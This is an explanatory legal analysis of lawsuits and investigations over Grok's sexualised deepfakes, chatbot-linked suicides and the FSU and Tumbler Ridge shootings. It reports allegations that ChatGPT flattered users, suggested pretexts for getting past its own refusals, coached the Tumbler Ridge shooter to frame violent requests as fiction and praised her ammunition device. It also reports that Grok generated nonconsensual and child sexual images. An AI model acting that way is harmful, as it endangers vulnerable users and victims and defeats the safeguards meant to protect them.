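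In May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Formal investigation comes before any trial and is not a finding of guilt. If they ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation. Musk therefore can't stop the case by staying away, though he can make it harder to finish. He called the original inquiry "politically motivated" and denied its accusations.

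This is the only European case here that could lead to a criminal conviction, and it is also the hardest to prove. Complicity generally requires knowingly helping with an offence, and a poor filter isn't enough to prove that. The prosecutors may have a theory about motive, as Vergnolle links to a March report in Le Monde that they suspected Musk of having encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value.

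### The American lawsuits

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026, each under its own consumer-protection law. The defendants include SpaceX, X and the former xAI. The two complaints are similar, and both draw heavily on investigations by journalists.

Virginia makes two kinds of argument, Rankin reports, one of which concerns design. The state argues that most major AI developers built their products so that they couldn't produce sexualised images, while xAI left out such safeguards and advertised a "spicy mode". It quotes Grok's published system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot), which told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was under age. If Virginia has quoted the prompt fairly, it is powerful evidence, because it shows what the company chose and not just what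 users managed to do.

The other argument is that the companies deceived people. Virginia alleges that X made "false, deceptive or misleading" statements in January when it said it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes, because the standalone app and website still allowed it. X's announcement of 14 January concerned the @grok account, so the company might reply that the announcement was literally accurate. The court would have to decide whether an ordinary reader would have taken it to cover Grok as a whole.

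With this second argument, the states avoid the difficulty the FTC had with Rytr, because Virginia can point to the companies' own words. But a consumer-protection claim is an awkward fit for the victims. The complaint accuses the companies of misrepresenting how they protected consumers from "exposure" to the images, while the worst injury was to the women and children in them, some of whom may never have used X.

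Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, the profits that the companies made from the violations, and a ban on further ones. Oregon's requests are similar. The total depends on what counts as one violation. At $2,500 each, 10,000 violations would cost $25 million, but the total would be trivial if the court counted each misleading statement only once. Virginia has left the number of violations to be proved at trial.

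Baltimore had made similar claims eight months earlier. Its suit of 24 March accuses xAI, X and SpaceX of deceptive practices and asks the court to order changes to Grok's design and marketing, according to Particle.news' *Dutch Court Orders Grok to Halt Nonconsensual Nude Images*.

Private plaintiffs sued even sooner. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in mid-January over sexualised images of her, and another woman filed a proposed class action in California about a week later. By November, several plaintiffs had alleged that Grok made naked images from photos taken when they were children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). These cases directly address the harm to the people shown, but they also face questions that the states can partly avoid, such as whether a chatbot is a product and whether Section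 230 protects a service that makes the picture itself.

One plaintiff has accused xAI of training Grok on images of the abuse she suffered. *Pédocriminalité : cette plainte pourrait forcer Elon Musk à détruire Grok* (Jonniaux, 2026) calls this the first case aimed at the model itself rather than its safeguards. xAI can't blame a user for what it put in its own training data, and a better filter would not undo the training, which is why the suit might, in Jonniaux's view, force Musk to destroy Grok. The allegation is so far unproven and would be difficult to prove, because the plaintiff would need to show that particular images were in an enormous collection that only xAI can inspect.

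xAI has challenged Minnesota's nudification law in court. The law took effect on 1 August 2026, with fines of up to $500,000, and Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the United States. In September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it, the second time the court had turned down such a request, according to PCWPlus.hu's *Nem sikerült felfüggesztenie az xAI-nak Minnesota szexuális deepfake-eket tiltó törvényét*. The law stays in force while the case continues, but the judge has not yet decided whether it is constitutional.

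In the filing for its stock-market listing, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic. That is more than 15 times the maximum total of the Dutch court's penalties.

### Bad actors

The company's response has changed little since the first week. X's safety account said at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In November the company responded to the state lawsuits by calling sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and saying that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok. It also said that people who try to make such material should face prosecution.

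The comparison with uploading leaves out xAI's role, since Grok makes the illegal picture, whereas an uploader already has it. The user may well have committed a crime by asking for the picture, but that doesn't mean the company is blameless.

In July 2026 xAI sued one of its users for the first time, according to Stanciuc's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). The defendant, a South Carolina man, was already facing criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) summarises the 12-page complaint xAI filed in a federal court in Texas, which alleges that he opened several accounts under false names, wrote prompts designed to fool Grok's moderation and turned innocent photos into explicit ones.

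If those allegations are true, the user worked hard to defeat a safeguard and is the kind of user the company has in mind. Courts may be reluctant to hold a developer responsible for what such a user does, if the safeguard was reasonable to begin with. But the suit also puts on record that a determined person could get Grok to produce child abuse images, and plaintiffs in the other cases will want to quote that.

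He is also not typical of the people who used Grok in early January. Most of those who asked it to put a stranger in a bikini didn't need false names or cunning prompts. The Guardian and Offlimits got their videos after the companies had announced new limits, and Offlimits told the court that making them was still easy with a free account. It is harder for xAI to describe users as having bypassed its safeguards when ordinary requests were enough.

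## Is user misuse a defence in chatbot suicide cases?

User misuse may be a defence, but no court appears to have ruled on the question by early December 2026. The leading case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that he broke its terms of use and worked around its safeguards. His parents dispute that this was misuse, arguing that ChatGPT responded to him as OpenAI had designed it to.

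Most misuse cases involve a user who harms someone else, such as the people who asked Grok to undress strangers in images. In a suicide case, the user is the person who died, sometimes a child who first opened the app for schoolwork. Families say the chatbot was a defective product, while companies say it worked and that the same conversations were a prohibited use of it.

### The Garcia ruling

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after long conversations with the app's role-playing chatbots. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her claims included negligence, product liability, wrongful death and breach of Florida's consumer-protection law, according to *In early ruling, federal judge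 defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025).

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, taking Garcia's factual allegations as true, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

Garcia's negligence claim alleged that the defendants knew the app could be dangerous and released it anyway. Conway ruled that this allegation made the risk foreseeable enough for the claim to continue.

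The product claims were harder because product liability law generally covers objects, not ideas. A publisher, for example, isn't strictly liable for what a book persuades a reader to do. Conway treated Character.AI as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. Garcia could therefore rely on the app's failure to check ages and its imitation of human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of such alleged defects.

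Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025) reports that Conway rejected this argument, but she did so only for the time being. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. She was not prepared to hold that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a platform that leaves its moderation to AI is still making an expressive choice. The company could have raised the argument again later with more evidence, so "product, not speech" overstates the ruling.

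Google did not run the app, but Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on the underlying technology at Google before founding their company, and Garcia alleged that Google later supported it. A component supplier can be liable if it substantially participates in building its part into a defective product. Conway found it plausible that Google had done so with its language models.

She also allowed a claim that Google had aided the wrongdoing. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, says the complaint sufficiently alleged that Google significantly helped Character.AI's operations and had actual knowledge of the harms. Google has said the two companies were separate and that it never designed or managed the app.

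In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, but did not disclose the terms. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) places the settlement in a wider campaign that applies the legal strategy used against social media companies to AI. Because the case settled, no jury examined Garcia's evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other courts can find her ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

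### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon discussing suicidal thoughts with it, TechSpot reports. His parents allege that it told him those thoughts were valid and later gave him information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. That last allegation could matter in a product case, because one way to prove a defective design is to show that a safer one was feasible.

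OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The answer, as PC Gamer quotes it, attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI relied on several of its terms:

- Users under 18 needed a parent's consent.
- Users could not use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.
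- Users could not bypass its safeguards. OpenAI says that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to do so, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.
- The terms limited OpenAI's liability, a point covered in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025).

OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

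The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's answer disturbing. He said that Adam had used ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to act, and accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT suggested the pretext Adam used to get past its refusals. If that is true, it is much harder to say that he defeated a safeguard.

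Some of OpenAI's wording is probably routine. Defendants tend to list every defence they might want, because they can lose one that they leave out. But "unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with terms that specifically forbid self-harm, since a company writes such a rule because it expects some users to break it.

Under California law, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was unforeseeable and was the sole cause of the injury. If the misuse was foreseeable, a jury can still reduce the damages to reflect the user's share of the fault. The defence therefore seems more likely to lower an award than to prevent one.

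The 100 referrals to help are evidence for both sides. They show that OpenAI had built a safeguard that worked at least some of the time. They also suggest that the system detected signs of danger more than 100 times and the conversations continued.

The terms are weaker against a child than against an adult. Minors can generally cancel their contracts, and requiring parental consent achieves little if nobody checks that a parent has consented.

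On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered the Raines' case to be coordinated with 11 others (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it. Murphy also put all 12 cases on hold until a coordinating trial judge took over, which stopped any challenge to the complaints in the meantime.

### The suits that followed

Lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California courts in November 2025 and asked to have them coordinated with the Raines' case. Five of the eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Two of those who died were minors. Users who survived brought the other three cases.

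According to the request for coordination, the plaintiffs in all eight cases blame ChatGPT's design, including its memory for personal details, its imitation of empathy and its sycophancy (mirroring and affirming what users feel). McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one of the suits, in which the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o.

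Four of the eight cases include a claim of negligence per se, under which breaking a law meant to protect people can itself establish carelessness. The lawyers cite California's criminal laws on involuntary manslaughter and assisting suicide. The assisting suicide law requires a deliberate act, which the families would presumably have to find in decisions made by people at OpenAI, since a chatbot has no intent that the law recognises.

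The number of cases has grown quickly. In late July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the total to reach at least 50, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). By 1 December, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026).

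Some of the 33 coordinated cases come from people who say that ChatGPT made them ill, and at least one concerns a user who killed his mother and then himself. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced two suits over illness in October, for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say they developed psychosis after months of conversations. In July a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

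OpenAI is the main target of these lawsuits, but a North Carolina couple have sued Google over Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school laptop. They allege that it "coached" her in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. A terms-of-use defence may be especially awkward for Google if the school supplied both the laptop and the chatbot.

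### Section 230

Besides misuse, AI companies have four main defences. OpenAI raised one, Section 230, in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. The two sides disagree about whether a chatbot writes its own replies or only recombines other people's text. The families add that their claims concern how OpenAI designed ChatGPT.

The Garcia ruling does not support Stan's statement that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, because Character Technologies had not raised the defence and so Conway did not decide it. There appears to be no ruling on the point in the San Francisco cases either.

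The closest guidance for those cases is the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases*, in which Judge Carolyn Kuhl held on 13 October 2023 that federal immunity did not bar a negligence claim over platforms that had allegedly harmed young users. A chatbot company would seem to have a weaker claim to immunity than those platforms, which at least carried other people's posts. Kuhl is a trial judge, so her ruling does not bind Schulman.

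### The First Amendment

Companies can argue that a chatbot's words are expression, like those of a novel or a song. They have a useful precedent from 1988, when a California appeals court rejected a suit that blamed a young man's suicide on Ozzy Osbourne's music. Many artists would say less if they had to consider how the most vulnerable listener might react.

The families can reply that a song is the same for every listener and the singer knows nothing about them, whereas ChatGPT responds to one person, who may have just told it that he wants to die. The families can also base claims on design choices that don't involve expression, such as the lack of an age check.

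Conway left the free speech question open in May 2025. Kuhl held in October 2023 that the First Amendment did not bar the negligence claim against the social media platforms. OpenAI has also raised a free speech defence in a federal case over a shooting at Florida State University, and a victim's widow was contesting it in October 2026, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

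The defence will probably be stronger in some suicide cases than in others. One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. It alleges that ChatGPT drew him into "dark philosophical statements" and romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics. Those allegations are partly about ideas, which Conway placed outside product liability. The suit also alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. This allegation fits a design claim better.

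### Is a chatbot a product?

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. The families say that OpenAI chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that such design decisions are defects like any other.

The two most relevant rulings differ on what counts as a product in product liability law. Kuhl decided in October 2023 that social media platforms were not products. Conway decided in May 2025 that Character.AI was one, as far as the claims concerned the app's design. Focal News describes the issue as central in the San Francisco cases, and Schulman does not appear to have decided it. The proceeding's official name, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, does not settle it.

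Murphy decided only that one judge should manage the cases together, so coordination was not a ruling on the merits either. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats coordination as a sign that claims about AI harm have become large-scale product litigation, which fairly describes the number of cases.

If OpenAI wins this argument, the families will lose their easiest route, but their cases can probably still go ahead. Kuhl allowed the negligence claim to continue even though she had rejected the product claims. To win on negligence, the families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, so its internal testing and its reasons for releasing GPT-4o would matter even more.

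### Did the user's own act break the chain of causation?

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. OpenAI argues that Adam Raine had serious risk factors long before he used ChatGPT. It notes that he told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, which suggests that others also had a chance to help.

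Under exceptions to the traditional rule, a defendant can be liable if it had a duty to prevent the suicide, or if its conduct caused the mental state that led to it. Many courts also ask whether the suicide was foreseeable. The families can argue that it was, because OpenAI's crisis messages were meant to address that danger.

Mathias Habib's lawyers seem to have anticipated the argument about earlier risk factors. Tech Justice Law says he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. That would rule out one other explanation for his death, but it wouldn't prove that ChatGPT caused it.

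Judge Conway allowed the wrongful-death claim in Garcia to proceed in May 2025. This only gave the plaintiff a chance to prove causation, and the case settled before she could. No court appears to have made a finding on causation in a chatbot suicide case after hearing evidence.

The evidence in chatbot suicide cases will be unusually detailed, because the chat logs can show each message and the reply to it. In most other suicide cases, nobody has a full record of what the defendant said to the person who died. But the logs can't show whether the person would have lived if the chatbot had refused to talk about suicide or if there had been no chatbot.

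### What the states and the FTC are doing

State attorneys general can avoid much of the argument about causation by suing over what companies told the public. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and mass shootings. Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

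Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that each suit mainly accuses OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents, and secondarily of collecting children's data without proper consent. The eight suits share the same lawyers and long identical passages, so they are more like one case filed in eight courts than eight independent investigations.

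The misuse defence is much less useful against such claims. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, it can hardly defend itself by saying that a teenager broke the terms of use. The states cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ as part of what they call a façade of safety. OpenAI could reply that words such as "trustworthy and reliable" are too general to prove false, and some of the states' examples may fail for that reason.

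The FTC began an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions on 11 September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for and limit harm to children, and how they tell parents about the risks. The agency used its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry can't produce a fine by itself, but the FTC can use what it learns in a later case. It is separate from the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that the agency confirmed in September 2026.

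### What the companies changed

Both companies announced new protections on the day that a family first sued them over a suicide, and added more over the following months.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Character.AI | Announced a pop-up directing users to a suicide-prevention line, and changes to its models for minors |
| 12 December 2024 | Character.AI | Announced a separate model for users under 18, days after families in Texas sued |
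| March 2025 | Character.AI | Began offering parents a weekly summary of their child's activity |
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI | Published plans to improve how it blocks content and to make emergency services easier to reach |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI | Introduced parental controls, with alerts to parents about possible self-harm |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI | Completed a ban on open-ended chat for users under 18 |
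| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI | Began estimating users' ages, so that it could apply teenage protections to accounts it judged to be minors' |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI | Withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, citing low use |

The timing of the first announcements suggests that the lawsuits influenced the companies, but regulators, legislators and the press were also putting pressure on them. Character.AI's ban is the most drastic change in the table. It came after Conway's ruling and less than three months after the FTC opened its inquiry, so it is hard to say which had more influence.

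Families may not always be able to use these changes as evidence. American courts generally don't allow plaintiffs to prove negligence by pointing to later safety improvements, because companies might then avoid making them. California makes an exception for strict product liability claims, which gives the families another reason to want ChatGPT treated as a product.

The changes also depend on someone using them. OpenAI's parental controls had been available for almost seven months when Mathias Habib died, but a parent has to set them up. His father said the family had never worried about ChatGPT.

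## Is an AI company responsible for a violent crime its user planned?

No court appears to have decided this question by early December 2026. OpenAI faces lawsuits over two mass shootings, one at Florida State University in April 2025 and one in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, because both suspected attackers had used ChatGPT. Florida is also investigating whether the company committed a crime.

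The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs seem to have the stronger case, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed and banned the shooter's account about eight months before she killed eight people. In the Florida case, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman was planning.

The people shot had no relationship with OpenAI, so the company can't blame them for breaking its terms of use, the way it blames Adam Raine. Its main defence is that it had no legal duty to protect them from one of its users.

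### What the Florida gunman is said to have asked

On 17 April 2025 a gunman opened fire near the student union at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with killing two people and injuring six, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). His trial was due to begin on 19 October 2026.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says Ikner asked ChatGPT what type of gun to use, which ammunition went with it and when he would encounter the most people on campus. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that the evidence in Ikner's criminal case includes more than 200 AI messages.

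This prosecutor's summary leaves out what Ikner told ChatGPT about his reasons. Hunters ask which ammunition fits a gun, and a student running a bake sale might ask when the campus is busiest. The same questions are much more alarming from someone who has already described a grievance or a wish to kill.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from many public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. It also said it gave the police information about the account after the shooting. The public availability of the answers is a good defense against the charge that ChatGPT gave Ikner something he could not have found elsewhere, but a weaker one against the charge that a system able to process the whole conversation should have detected the danger.

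### Could prosecutors convict OpenAI?

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI on 21 April 2026. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), explains that under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "we would be charging them with murder".

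Uthmeier's claim is doubtful because Florida's standard jury instructions require proof that the helper consciously intended the crime to happen and did or said something meant to bring it about. A shop clerk who tells a customer which ammunition fits his gun isn't guilty of murder unless the clerk intended the killing. The claim therefore depends on how much Ikner revealed.

Prosecutors also can't charge a chatbot, so they would have to show intent at OpenAI. A company generally commits a crime through the people who act for it, and it is very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI wanted Ikner to shoot people. Uthmeier has acknowledged being in "uncharted territory" and not knowing whether OpenAI is criminally liable. He said his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what".

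The phrase "should have done" describes negligence, which doesn't fit a charge of aiding murder. Florida's offence of manslaughter by culpable negligence would fit better, because it doesn't require an intent to kill. But prosecutors would still have to prove reckless disregard for human life, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness.

The subpoenas suggest that the office is looking for this kind of evidence. It demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on threats of violence and on reporting possible crimes to the police. It also demanded lists of managers and ChatGPT staff at three dates, including the day of the shooting. These records could show whether particular people knew of a danger and accepted it. OpenAI does not appear to have been charged so far.

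### Florida's lawsuits

Florida's civil suit of 1 June 2026 is easier to win because it doesn't require criminal intent. In its complaint, Florida calls ChatGPT a dangerous product, and Stan writes that the penalties could reach billions of dollars. The state also makes consumer-protection claims and wants the court to declare ChatGPT and Sam Altman a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

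A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with a right everyone shares, such as public safety. States sued opioid makers under this theory. Many companies settled, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021. The theory appeals to a state because it concerns harm to the public as a whole, so the state may not have to show exactly how ChatGPT contributed to one shooting.

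OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, away from a state jury, but a federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The judge decided only which court should hear the case, not whether OpenAI is liable.

Two weeks later Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for an injunction. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes an order that would bar OpenAI from developing models without guardrails from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) makes the request sound broader, like a complete stop to development. Even the narrower order would go far beyond what happened at the university, where the accused was an adult.

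At least two private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI in federal court over the Florida State University shooting: the widow of a man who was killed and a survivor, Reese Gourley. Gourley sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, according to Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company has also raised a free speech defence, which the widow is contesting. The court does not appear to have ruled on dismissal by early December.

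### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself.

OpenAI's automated safeguards had flagged her account in June 2025, after conversations about gun violence, and passed it to human reviewers. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. In a letter to Canadian officials on 26 February 2026, OpenAI said its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold at the time for referring a case to police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.

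The plaintiffs describe that decision differently. A complaint by Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant, alleges that OpenAI's investigations team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company rejected the recommendation twice. It also alleges that worries about OpenAI's reputation and valuation influenced the decision. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province's own suit, citing whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff.

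OpenAI denies that Altman was involved or that it was protecting its valuation. Both sides agree that staff saw the account and that nobody called the police, but they dispute who decided not to call and why. Internal messages from June 2025 should settle much of this if the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain them.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT told her how to get round its safeguards by presenting mass-shooting scenarios as fictional or hypothetical. It also reported that the chatbot praised a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made and suggested improvements, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). According to Stacey's complaint, Van Rootselaar received her last message from ChatGPT on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School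 Shooting Timing".

OpenAI says the plaintiffs are quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of the user's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It adds that after a series of cautious replies in late 2025, she complained about its newer models, said she would switch to another company's AI, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) cites TechCrunch as observing that OpenAI doesn't necessarily deny, in this defence, what the chatbot is accused of doing.

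That is a fair point, since a model could refuse 1,800 times and still give some very harmful answers. This also raises the question of why so many refusals to one user did not prompt another human review.

### Who has sued, and where

The family of a critically wounded victim of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting had sued OpenAI by April 2026. Teachers, students and a principal sued in a federal court in California on 2 September, alleging that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims in all.

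British Columbia joined them on 21 September. It wants damages for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The provincial attorney general told Weichel (2026) that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

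OpenAI also tried to keep the chat logs in the lawsuits secret, citing the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a blanket seal but allowed narrow redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons. She pointed out that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it.

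The company has also argued that a court elsewhere would be more suitable for the cases. The choice could affect how much OpenAI pays, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. It could also affect how a court can use a letter in which Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", because a British Columbia law stops courts there from treating an apology as an admission of fault. In any court, the apology would not by itself show that OpenAI had a legal duty to call the police.

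### When the law requires a warning

People in the United States generally have no duty to stop someone else's crime, even if they easily could. A neighbour who hears a man threaten his brother and does nothing may have behaved badly but usually owes the brother no compensation.

One exception applies to special relationships, in which the law expects one person to protect or control another. The best-known example is the California Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Tarasoff*. A student at Berkeley had told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later.

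In *Tarasoff*, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. California later narrowed the rule by statute, making therapists liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states differ, and a Florida appeals court declined to follow *Tarasoff* in 1991, which may help OpenAI in the university cases.

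A duty to warn that requires an identifiable victim can exclude threats from very dangerous people. In 1980 the California Supreme Court ruled on a case in which a county had released a boy who had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood. He did so within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn local families, because he had not threatened a particular child.

Another exception applies when the defendant helped create the danger. A company can argue that it had no duty to rescue anyone if it only failed to intervene, but it owes ordinary care, even without a special relationship, if its own conduct made an attack more likely.

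The Tumbler Ridge families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, which is a civil claim as well as a crime. In California, they would have to prove that OpenAI actually knew of the planned wrong and gave substantial help. In 2023, the US Supreme Court interpreted similar language in a federal anti-terrorism law narrowly. It ruled for Twitter, Google and Facebook, which had allegedly known that Islamic State used their services but had no real connection with the nightclub attack at issue.

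### How the two cases compare

| | Florida State University | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI's staff knew | OpenAI says it could not have known the plan | They reviewed and banned one account in June 2025 |
| How identifiable the target was | Florida says Ikner asked about busy times on campus | OpenAI says that more than 10,000 messages mentioned neither the school nor any plaintiff |
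| What ChatGPT allegedly contributed | Answers about guns, ammunition and timing | Violent stories, advice on weapons and ways round the safeguards |
| Next step | Rulings on dismissal, and the state's request for an injunction | Hearing on dismissal on 11 February 2027 |

OpenAI argues that it lacks a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient makes a "serious threat against a readily identifiable person". If the court accepts that comparison, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will have difficulty, because OpenAI is not a therapist and a conversation about gun violence that names no place is more like the boy's threat in 1980 than the threat against Tarasoff.

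The comparison with therapists also helps the plaintiffs in some ways. A therapist has only memory and notes from an hour a week, while OpenAI has a complete record of the conversations and can end the relationship at any moment. OpenAI had also set up a team to decide when to call the police. Under an older rule of negligence law, someone who takes on a protective task can be liable for doing it carelessly, though usually only if the carelessness increased the risk or others relied on the task being done. Reliance would be hard to prove here because people in Tumbler Ridge had never heard of the team.

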